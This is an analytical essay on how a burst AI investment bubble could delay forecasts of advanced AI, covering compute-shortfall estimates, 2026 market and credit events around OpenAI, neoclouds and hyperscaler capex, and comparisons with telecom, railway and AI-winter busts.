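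A bust might also change what researchers work on. In an online discussion of an AI crash, one participant expected that cheap chips and less pressure to release products would free researchers to try new model designs, which might need less data and compute. A participant in another discussion said the boom's money had gone mostly into data centres and quick product improvements, so exploratory research might lose little in a bust. Both predictions are guesses. It is also hard to predict when new designs will arrive, so they are more a reason for uncertainty about the dates than a reason to expect no delay.

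### How much compute a burst bubble might cost

A commenter in another online discussion, writing around the end of 2025, expected the largest models of 2029 to 2031 to use 100 to 400 times the training compute of the best models on sale when the comment was written. The commenter estimated that if the bubble burst, compute might be as little as a third of the more optimistic part of that range, 200 to 400 times. That would still be an increase of roughly 70 to 130 times.

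The estimate depends on one surviving company needing only $40 billion to $80 billion a year by 2030, to run two to four gigawatts of compute for training and as much again for serving customers. The commenter noted that Google had long spent that much on data centres, and that survivors could hire failed companies' researchers and take over their half-built sites. The commenter also thought $50 billion a year was a very conservative guess for the leading developer's revenue by 2030.

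OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached about that level by autumn 2026, four years early. The floor under compute therefore looks likely to hold, as long as revenue doesn't fall far and creditors don't take most of it.

The delay from a threefold shortfall in training compute depends on how fast compute is growing. The commenter projects that training compute will grow 2,000-fold to 10,000-fold from 2022 to 2030, or about 2.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year. At that pace, developers would make up the shortfall in about a year. But the commenter also expected growth to slow at the end of the build-out to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. If that rate is 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, making up the same shortfall would take just over four years.

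If training survives as this argument expects, leaving out contractions causes almost no error in forecast dates before about 2028 and perhaps a year's error in many later ones. The error reaches about four years only if advanced AI needs all the compute that the build-out was going to provide. The commenter added that the loss might matter less because developers may run short of training text before 2030, which would make extra compute less useful. The threefold figure is one person's judgement, with no model behind it, but it is a useful guide to what "training would survive" means in practice.

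### A bust as a sign of weak technology

Suppose AI stops improving however much compute developers buy. Investors would eventually withdraw, but advanced AI would be delayed mainly because it needed a new idea, not because funding was cut. Forecasts already leave room for this. After Halstead's adjustments, for example, there is a 20% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035 or never.

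In October 2025, participants in an online discussion asked whether a burst bubble should change people's minds about near-term AGI. One of them distinguished two roles that money plays. It is an input, because less money means less training, and an indicator, because investors who leave may know something about the technology. In a hypothetical example that separates the two roles, scaling up current methods has a 70% chance of leading to advanced AI in 2032, and if it fails, advanced AI arrives in 2050. A bust has a 20% chance if scaling works and a 60% chance if it fails.

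| Does scaling work? | Is there a bust? | Chance | Date if a bust costs no time | Date if a bust delays training by two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 56% | 2032 | 2032 |
| Yes | Yes | 14% | 2032 | 2034 |
| No | No | 12% | 2050 | 2050 |
| No | Yes | 18% | 2050 | 2050 |

The average date is in 2037 in both columns. The two-year delay moves it by only about three months because it matters only in the 14% of cases where scaling works and a bust happens. But someone who saw a bust should raise the chance that scaling has failed from 30% to 56%, and make the average date about five and a half years later. Less than one of those years comes from the lost money. The rest comes from bad news about the technology, which the original forecast had already allowed for with its 30% chance of failure. Adding all five and a half years to the forecast before any bust would count that chance twice.

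In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. He mentioned both the loss of investment and what a crash might indicate about the market's expectations, but didn't separate them, so only part of the added time is due to lost investment.

The three-month figure depends on busts being much more common when scaling fails. If a bust were 32% likely whether or not scaling failed, the error would be about five months. It would be about eight months if the lost money also slowed the search for a new approach, which is likely because that search would need researchers and compute too.

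The participant who separated the two roles also thought that anyone who would push their dates back after a crash should have moved them forward when investment surged. That seems right, and it is a problem for a forecaster who treats the boom as proof of progress but would dismiss a bust as noise.

### Storm's case that scaling will fail

Storm takes a strong sceptical view, arguing that the data-centre boom is a bubble "without doubt" and that scaling "must fail", and names four bottlenecks. More money would help with only some of them, so they would affect forecast dates differently.

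| Bottleneck | Part of Storm's evidence | Would more money bring advanced AI sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue is too low | The consultancy Bain estimates that AI companies will need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and fall $800 billion short | Yes, if models keep improving |
| Companies borrow heavily to buy short-lived chips | J.P. Morgan expects the industry to need about $1.5 trillion from bond markets in five years | Yes, if models keep improving |
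| Construction is too slow | One manufacturer of gas turbines for power plants was quoting delivery in 2030 in late 2025 | Only slowly |
| Scaling has stopped working | Language models match patterns without a sound model of the world, so they keep making mistakes | No |

Only the last bottleneck is mainly about what AI can do. Storm connects it to the first, because customers won't pay much for models they can't trust. But low revenue and heavy debt could also cause a bust while models were still improving, which is the case a downside loop would represent. Slow construction would limit compute even in a boom, and forecasts that assume limits on chips and energy already account for some of that delay.

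The evidence for weak AI revenue is out of date. Storm argues that the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue, because a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025. But by Storm's own figures, the cost per token fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, so a query that uses 100 times as many tokens costs only about twice as much. Storm also calculates that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is about 4 million subscribers, but it is 40 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on compute for paying customers.

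Storm's technical evidence is also from 2025. It includes a METR study in which programmers who used early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer to do their work. In early 2026, AI was improving faster than Cotra and other forecasters had expected, so the claim that scaling had already hit a wall looks wrong. If scaling does hit a wall later, forecasts that rely on it could be too early by many years. Adding a downside loop to those forecasts would correct almost none of that error, because the error would come from too much confidence that scaling works.

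### When the money runs out but the technology works

A contributor to one of the online discussions reversed Storm's kind of argument, reasoning that a bubble would show that language models are not a quick path to AGI, because if they were, AI would not be in a bubble. This assumes that the companies that build AGI would earn enough from it, and soon enough, to repay their investors. The contributor undermined this assumption by also arguing that AI might disappoint investors even if it transformed the economy, because free models are only a few months to a year behind the best ones and limit what anyone can charge.

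This kind of competition is already visible. Storm's paper puts the price per million tokens at $0.14 for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and $7.50 for OpenAI's o1. At those prices, a news website that processes 500 million tokens a month would pay $70 for R1 or $3,750 for o1. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble* calls OpenAI and Anthropic "financially fragile" partly because their product is becoming a commodity. The jump in token use in November 2026 is also consistent with this competition. Customers bought 79% more tokens, presumably because they found them useful, but spent only 8% more.

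Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Todd lists a recession, higher interest rates and a crash elsewhere in the market, and thinks a sell-off could start just because AI revenue failed to double in a year. Nvidia's share price fell 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a falling share price is weak evidence about whether the technology is working. In the October 2025 discussion, the participant who separated the two roles gave more examples, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble with chip production in Taiwan. These would make AI harder to fund or build without showing that it had stopped improving.

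Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, asks whether there is enough capital to fund everyone's AI spending plans. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Wall Street is worried about the cost of money and how slowly revenue is arriving, not about whether AI works. He expects the build-out to go ahead, but more slowly.

A bust that started in any of these ways would leave training budgets short while models kept improving. Weak technology would then explain little of the delay, and a forecast that left out the bust would be too early by roughly the chance that scaling works and such a bust happens, multiplied by the length of the delay. In the invented example, where scaling has a 70% chance of working, a 50% chance of a bust that delayed training by two years would make the forecast's average date about eight months too early.

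## What happened when AI revenue and credit disappointed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI share prices fell, lenders pulled back from data centres and OpenAI missed its own revenue targets. The year is therefore a partial test of whether weak returns affect training budgets. By December 5, weak returns had affected share prices, neoclouds' borrowing costs and OpenAI's fundraising, but no large developer or hyperscaler was reported in the news to have cut capex or training because of them. However, several companies that build data centres for developers could not raise the money they needed, which could reduce the compute available for training from 2027 on.

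### The June fall in chip shares

On a Friday in June, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers' shares, fell 10.3%, its worst day in more than six years. The Nasdaq fell 4.2%. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*, one cause was that Broadcom had reported very fast growth in AI sales but had not raised its longer-term AI sales forecast. Investors had expected even more growth, so they sold shares in companies whose sales were still rising.

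Some customers also found AI more expensive than they had planned. Uber capped its employees' use of AI after they spent a year's budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI was saving them much less than they had projected. Most of the companies still planned to spend more on it, so the survey is evidence of disappointment but not of falling demand.

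Borrowing continued at first. AI-related debt issued worldwide in June totaled $113 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills (2026) in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*. Companies had probably arranged much of that borrowing before chip shares fell, but the one-day fall clearly did not close the debt market.

### OpenAI's corrected run rate

In early October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, after earlier indicating a figure close to $70 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, and pays those companies about 16% of the money.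 OpenAI leaves such sales out.

Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the investors calculated the figure themselves. They assumed a run rate of $40 billion for August and applied the 70% revenue growth OpenAI had told them about, which gave about $70 billion. If the 70% was right and September's figure was $50 billion, the correct starting point was about $29 billion.

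In both accounts, the missing $20 billion was an accounting difference, and OpenAI had not lost any customers. Its run rate had grown two and a half times since the start of the year. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell anyway on the day the details came out. A forecasting model that calculated spending from actual revenue would have shown no shock in October, but one that used investors' expected revenue would have shown a fall of nearly 30%.

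### Lenders pull back

Lending had already shrunk by then. Monthly issuance of AI-related debt fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals are erratic, and one deal the size of the $40 billion that Elon Musk said SpaceX borrowed in the autumn would have nearly tripled September's figure. But rising interest rates also suggest that credit tightened. Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell, cited by Infobae, said that yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7% by the autumn. Bloomberg counted at least 18 riskier data-centre financings with yields of 10% or more. It also spoke to over 30 bankers and fund managers, all of whom said that money for data centres had become much harder to find.

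The neocloud CoreWeave had the most visible trouble. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, so a high yield means investors doubt they will be repaid. The yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in mid-October. On November 25 its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Parekh relays a New York Times report that bond prices in October implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. The company leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it could be left paying for data centres it can't rent out.

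Demand for CoreWeave's computing power still looked strong when the squeeze began. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and that its chief executive called it "largely sold out through 2027". Prices for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in three months. Reports of unsold servers and falling rents came later in November, so demand may have weakened since. But at the start of the squeeze, lenders were worrying about a company with more orders than it could fill. A forecasting model in which spending falls only when demand falls would have missed the squeeze.

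Several other companies struggled to raise money, as Parekh, Mills and Infobae describe.

| Company | What it does | Trouble raising money |
|---|---|---|
| Firmus | Neocloud backed by Nvidia | Shelved a share sale that sought a valuation above $30 billion |
| SB Energy | Plans data centres, mostly for OpenAI | Put a share sale on hold while needing $174 billion of capital |
| Nebius | Neocloud that supplies Microsoft | Had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion its planned sites need |
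| Oracle | Is building a campus in New Mexico for OpenAI | About $18 billion of bank loans for the campus fell into "stressed" territory |
| Volta Infrastructure Holdings | AI cloud company | Paid more than 11% on a $5 billion loan |

SB Energy matters most for training. It has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but hasn't finished any data centres. If it cannot raise the money to build them, OpenAI will have less compute in a few years than it planned, even if OpenAI never cuts its own budget.

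Lenders gave specific reasons for refusing deals. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could cancel if construction ran more than three months late. Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares, said Ares would not lend against chips because he didn't know how to judge how fast they lose value. KKR, another investment firm, avoided remote sites because they would be hard to reuse when a lease ended. An executive at a large European bank said it was close to its limit for lending to the sector. That limit has little to do with AI's returns, because banks restrict how much of one kind of debt they hold.

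Analysts at Bank of America said in late October that capital remained ample for borrowers with good credit ratings and for projects that suppliers had guaranteed, according to Ma, though those guarantees were attracting more scrutiny. The trading firm Citadel Securities warned that the guarantees could drag down even the largest technology companies, but did not expect an imminent credit crisis. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default had hit record levels. Alphabet's cost may still be low even at a record, because investors had hardly ever worried about its debt before.

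### OpenAI misses its targets

OpenAI, which was raising money when the squeeze arrived, first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At the end of October it cut the target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By early December it had raised about $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

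The valuation fell by 11%, but OpenAI raised only half of its original $30 billion target. Raising the full amount would have meant selling a little over 2% of the company at either valuation, so the lower price can't explain much of the gap. Investors wanted fewer shares than OpenAI had hoped to sell at that price, and OpenAI preferred a smaller round to a much lower price. People close to the deal told the Financial Times that OpenAI had pressed existing investors hard to put in more.

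OpenAI then released its GPT-6.2 models on November 17. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) describes scathing reviews from well-known early testers, one of whom called the models almost unusable for really complex tasks. At the end of November, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter who blamed the slowdown largely on GPT-6.2 (republished in Hindustan Times, 2026).

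NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates from the 20% shortfall that OpenAI's target was about $62 billion. 虎嗅网 cites October reports that OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would make the shortfall nearly 30%. The next day, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%, partly because of OpenAI's news.

OpenAI nevertheless expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion, 16% above its earlier estimate. A run rate of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the $13 billion OpenAI expected for the fourth quarter. The shortfall therefore barely affects 2026 and would mostly reduce revenue in 2027, when OpenAI expects $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

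Meanwhile OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from $8 billion in 2025 and above the $25 billion it had expected at the start of the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half, when revenue and credit were disappointing. Rising hardware costs explain part of the increase, so OpenAI's compute probably grew by less than its spending did. Still, the increase in spending is the opposite of what the downside loop predicts, at least for its first few months.

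OpenAI could afford this because it had raised so much money. It said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If its run rate stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, revenue would be $55 billion short of plan, and if costs didn't change, cash burn would rise from the planned $40 billion to $95 billion. OpenAI could pay for one such year, but not for a second without new money or deep cuts. This somewhat overstates the cash burn because some costs would fall with sales, but Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's cash reserves at just over $100 billion, which would leave it less room. Either way, OpenAI's savings could postpone a cut in training by about a year after revenue stalled.

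### The money that still flowed

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November. They traded well below that price on November 25, but by December 3 they had risen to about $120, 45% above the offering price. Share prices that swing this much in eight days are a poor guide to what AI will earn.

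Investors had moved money between developers more than they had withdrawn it, and Anthropic's accounts gave them a reason to prefer Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter was about 70% higher than OpenAI's, its operating loss was $567 million, and its operations brought in about $2.6 billion of cash. With the $81 billion added, the cash and credit it had at the end of September come to about $228 billion, more than three times the compute and other commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027.

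The largest technology companies also spent more than ever. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Together the five took in $31.8 billion less cash from their operations than they spent, and only Microsoft took in enough to cover its spending.

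The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company listed in 2012.

The companies covered the gap with outside money. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, Oracle planned to raise $20 billion, and Microsoft borrowed $25 billion. The credit rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative because of its cash flow and uncertain capex plans. Meta acknowledged in a filing that raising money was getting harder, and a committee of its board concluded that it should raise money sooner, before other companies used up what was available.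 Tighter credit therefore led Meta to raise money earlier, but not to cut its spending.

The businesses that pay for this spending were weakening, partly because of AI. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Alphabet's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as search links. Its shares fell 12% in a day, the most since it listed in 2004, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. If AI answers replace search pages before they earn as much from advertising, better AI could reduce the cash Google has for training. None of the forecasting models described earlier includes this effect.

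### What companies cut

Microsoft made the clearest reduction of any large company. On October 28 it lowered its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, as Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports. Amy Hood, its finance chief, blamed delays at outside companies that were supposed to deliver computing capacity between July and September. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in those months, about $5 billion less than planned, which accounts for the whole forecast cut.

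Other evidence supports Microsoft's explanation, although the company had an obvious motive to blame its suppliers. Revenue from Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, and Hood expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Satellite images examined by the research firm Aterio showed that a Texas data centre the neocloud IREN was building for Microsoft still had no backup generators or cooling equipment on October 21, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

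Microsoft's shift in spending toward short-lived assets such as chips looks more like caution. These assets made up about 75% of its capex, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). Those shares imply that spending on long-lived assets such as buildings fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion, even though total capex rose by about 30%. Companies can rent out chips at once, whereas a building started in 2026 adds capacity only in 2027 or 2028. However, the figures include finance leases, which companies record in full when each lease starts, so one quarter's split could easily be due to timing.

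Microsoft also offered voluntary departure programmes to about 60,000 employees to control its budget, but kept its chip plans. In early November, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. IREN pushed its target of $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027.

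Training budgets are harder to check than capex. A company has to publish its capex, but a developer can move compute from research to paying customers without telling anyone, and OpenAI had not yet published a prospectus. The lack of any reported cut is therefore good evidence that companies did not cut spending on data centres, but weaker evidence that developers did not cut training budgets.

In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to raise capex, the smallest share since May 2020. Fund managers who want lower capex may be too quick to predict it. Customers were more confident. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budget, but they answered between May and July, before the squeeze.

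### Plans before and after the squeeze

Where a figure exists from both before and after the autumn, the plans of the largest companies barely changed.

| Plan or forecast | Before the squeeze | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's capex in 2026 | $175 billion | about $170 billion |
| Alphabet's capex in 2026 | $195 billion to $205 billion | unchanged |
| Amazon's capex in 2026 | about $220 billion | about $220 billion |
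| Growth in nine cloud companies' capex in 2027, by TrendForce | 50% | 60% |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| OpenAI's latest funding round | $30 billion | $20 billion |

For 2027, Alphabet expects capex above $300 billion, roughly 50% more than in 2026. SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion to $278 billion, mostly on data centres for its AI business, and will need a lot of outside money.

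The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of capital spending on October 14, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports. It expects nine companies, including the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. The squeeze had only just begun, so the forecast can't reflect much of it. Higher prices also explain part of the increase. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by over 90% in 2027 but the number shipped by only about 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Newer servers also do more work, but TrendForce links some of the extra cost to shortages, especially of memory. If shortages keep pushing prices up, a training budget that rises by 40% may buy little extra compute.

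After the US elections in November, the credit rating agency Moody's forecast that five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026). That is growth of roughly a quarter, though both figures are minimums. In July, before the squeeze, the bank UBS had forecast the same rate for hyperscalers in 2027 and only 6% in 2028, as Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, so they are not a proper before-and-after comparison, but they suggest that the autumn did not change the outlook for 2027 much.

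These forecasts all include a slowdown in capex growth. TrendForce expects growth to fall from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, and UBS expected far slower growth than that before anyone corrected OpenAI's revenue figure. Forecasters should therefore not attribute all of a slowdown in 2027 to weak returns.

Moody's analysts warned that if cash keeps lagging behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at companies with weaker finances. The six companies generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, less than they planned to spend. The five hyperscalers alone had about $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly fall outside the usual measure of debt.

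Some investors had already lowered their forecasts. On November 11, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said on CNBC that spending on data centres up to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion she had been projecting. Spread over four years, that is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, which would mean no growth after 2027. Her estimate was offhand, but this kind of slowdown would delay AI most, because the models' forecasts for the 2030s are based on compute continuing to grow.

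The big companies will say more about 2027 when they report their next results early that year. If weak returns lead to cuts, the cuts will probably appear first in those reports.

### Delays with other causes

Data centres were also late for reasons unrelated to AI revenue. Parekh cites the data firm RegLayer, which counted at least 47 large projects withdrawn, delayed or blocked in 2026. More than 1,000 US communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure, according to the Financial Times, and a University of Pennsylvania poll found that over 60% of Americans opposed new data centres near them. Local opposition can stop a fully funded project, so it would have reduced compute even if every developer had beaten its revenue target.

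Reuters reported that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections on November 3 added to worries about neoclouds, because investors feared tougher AI regulation and more obstacles to construction. Some of the rise in CoreWeave's bond yield between mid-October and late November may therefore reflect politics. How much is unclear, since the election, the falling share prices and the debt worries all came within a few weeks of each other.

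Problems getting power, permits and equipment delayed many other sites. ServerNews reports an estimate that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 could slip into 2027 or later. The investment bank Jefferies found that by mid-2026 builders had started only half of the sites due to open by the end of the year. In New Jersey, regulators fined a developer building for Nebius $1 million for running generators without permission. According to Key4biz, a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European cities. Makers of the memory that AI chips need had sold nearly all of their output for 2027 and 2028.

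Construction delays can also cause credit trouble. Many tenants can leave if a site is late. Anthropic, for instance, can cancel a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a project in West Virginia slips. In September, Oracle gave notice that it would invoke force majeure, a clause for events outside a company's control, to postpone payments if its New Mexico campus was late. Lenders who see such clauses charge more or refuse to lend, so a late electrical transformer can tighten credit in a way that looks like doubt about AI's returns. Rising interest rates had the same effect on neoclouds, which have to keep borrowing.

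Safety decisions may explain part of OpenAI's shortfall. In the autumn it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it decided the model did not meet its safety standards. GPT-6, released in September, had raised revenue by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so a successful launch in October might have kept revenue growing. This is speculation, and there is better evidence that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 caused the shortfall. A developer that pauses training for safety reasons also falls behind a forecast that assumes constant progress, however much money it has.

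Safety also affected OpenAI's access to money. The company had confidentially filed for a share sale in June, but in September Sam Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. Without the money a share sale might have raised, OpenAI had to turn to private investors just as they were becoming more cautious.

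## How deep and how long earlier investment busts were

By December 2026, no large AI company was known to have cut its spending because of weak returns, so the likely size of such a cut has to be estimated from earlier busts. Annual spending fell by about half in US telecommunications after 2000, by four-fifths on British railways after 1847 and by about an eighth at Meta in 2023. Meta passed its old peak the next year, but US broadband companies still hadn't passed theirs in 2024. In most of these busts people kept using and improving the technology, partly because they could rely on what companies had already built, which AI developers would find harder.

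### US telecommunications after 2000

In the late 1990s, phone and internet companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable because they believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that it was only doubling. At that rate, traffic would grow eightfold in three years, not a thousandfold. OECD's *After the telecommunications bubble* describes how the companies cut investment sharply when they ran into financial trouble.

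The trade association USTelecom has the longest record of capex by US broadband providers. According to its *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), capex peaked at $118.1 billion in 2000 and fell 52% to $57.0 billion in 2003. It has never returned to that peak, even before adjusting for inflation. The highest year since 2001 was 2022, at $102.4 billion, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024.

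Other measures of the fall range from 26% to 60%. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, by Doms at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, added up the accounts of publicly traded carriers and found that their investment fell 60%, from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. For 2001, government figures showed a drop of only 7%, compared with 25% in the companies' accounts. Doms suspected that the government figure was too small, given the bankruptcies and the revenue that equipment makers lost.

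Spending on communication equipment across all US businesses fell by a third, from $123.3 billion in 2000 to $82.2 billion in 2003, and didn't pass its 2000 level until 2015 (FRED, *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*, 2026). Spending on communication structures fell 26% from its 2001 peak and recovered by 2006 (FRED, *Private fixed investment in structures*).

Technical progress slowed only a little. Doms's rough measure of it, the quality-adjusted price of computers, fell 21% a year from 1995 to 2000 and 14% a year from 2000 to 2003, and the slower rate was about the same as in the early 1990s. Because computers got cheaper, the bust was also smaller than it looked in dollars. US businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but the amount of computing equipment they bought fell by only 3.5%.

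If AI developers' spending fell 52% over three years while chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, developers would still buy about as much computing power in the third year as at the peak. Their total stock of compute would keep growing for a while. But OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so flat purchases would still be a severe slowdown.

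### British railways after 1847

British investors put far more into railways in the 1840s, relative to the size of the economy, than Americans later put into telecommunications. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), railway investment peaked at £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP. By 1850 it had fallen 70%, and in 1856 it reached a low of £9.0 million, 80% below the peak. It was still only £10.9 million in 1860, before another railway boom that decade, so recovery took at least 14 years.

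Investors had expected too much revenue from the new lines. Railway revenue rose 61% between 1845 and 1848, but the network more than doubled in length, so revenue per mile fell 27%. As with AI in 2026, revenue was growing fast but still disappointed investors.

Railway companies kept building long after their shares began to fall, because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. The network grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 6,621 miles in 1850 and 10,433 miles in 1860. Between 1850 and 1860, passenger numbers rose from 72.9 million to 153.5 million and freight rose from 38 million to 88 million tons (Ville 2004, *Transport*).

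It is harder to tell whether railway technology kept improving at the same pace. Ville estimates that productivity on the railways grew 2.2% a year from 1830 to 1860, faster than on roads, canals or ships, but this average covers both the boom and the bust.

An earlier, smaller railway boom ended less badly. Investment peaked at £11.0 million in 1839, fell 56% to £4.8 million in 1843 and passed its old peak in 1845. Odlyzko notes that people later thought this boom had collapsed too early, because projects begun during it succeeded. That experience encouraged the much larger mistake of the 1840s. The earlier boom also shows that a deep cut can reverse within two years of its low if the early investments become profitable.

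### AI research after 1973 and 1987

Funding for AI research has also collapsed before, in periods called AI winters. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

Britain's Science Research Council helped pay for an AI department at Edinburgh University in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI research wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, so it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review the work. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) gives a more neutral reason, that the council was receiving more and more applications and needed a general view of the field. But the report has a chapter called "Past Disappointments", and British AI research shrank a great deal after it was published in 1973. DARPA, the US military's research agency,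 made cuts at about the same time.

This resembles the downside loop, but the money came from very few sources. According to the National Academies, AI research in the United States grew largely on public funding, mostly from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. One agency's change of mind could therefore do great damage. AI developers in 2026 had customers, shareholders, lenders and rich parent companies.

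The second winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were specialised computers for running AI programs, and cheaper general-purpose computers had become good enough to replace them. Some public funding continued after the collapse. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which Roland and Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002), ran from 1983 to 1993.

There is no reliable total for AI research spending in either AI winter, so these cases can't show how deep a cut might be. Even the length of the first winter is disputed. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. The six-year durations are therefore based on conventional dates, not on measurements of how long spending stayed low.

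Progress continued in both periods, partly because research was cheap. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits with a tiny fraction of the compute a modern model needs. A researcher who lost a grant could often carry on with an ordinary computer, but nobody could train a frontier model on one in 2026.

### Meta after its shares fell in 2022

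Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, when its revenue shrank slightly and many investors objected to its spending on virtual reality. Meta reported capex of about $32 billion in 2022, $28 billion in 2023 and $39 billion in 2024. Capex fell 12% in 2023 and passed its 2022 peak the next year.

Measured against Meta's plans, the cut was about twice as deep. In October 2022 the company expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, and it ended up spending about 23% less than the middle of that range. Some of the reduction came from a switch to a cheaper data-centre design that also suited AI better. Meta kept releasing AI models during the cut, including Llama 2 in July 2023, and its capital spending reached about $72 billion in 2025.

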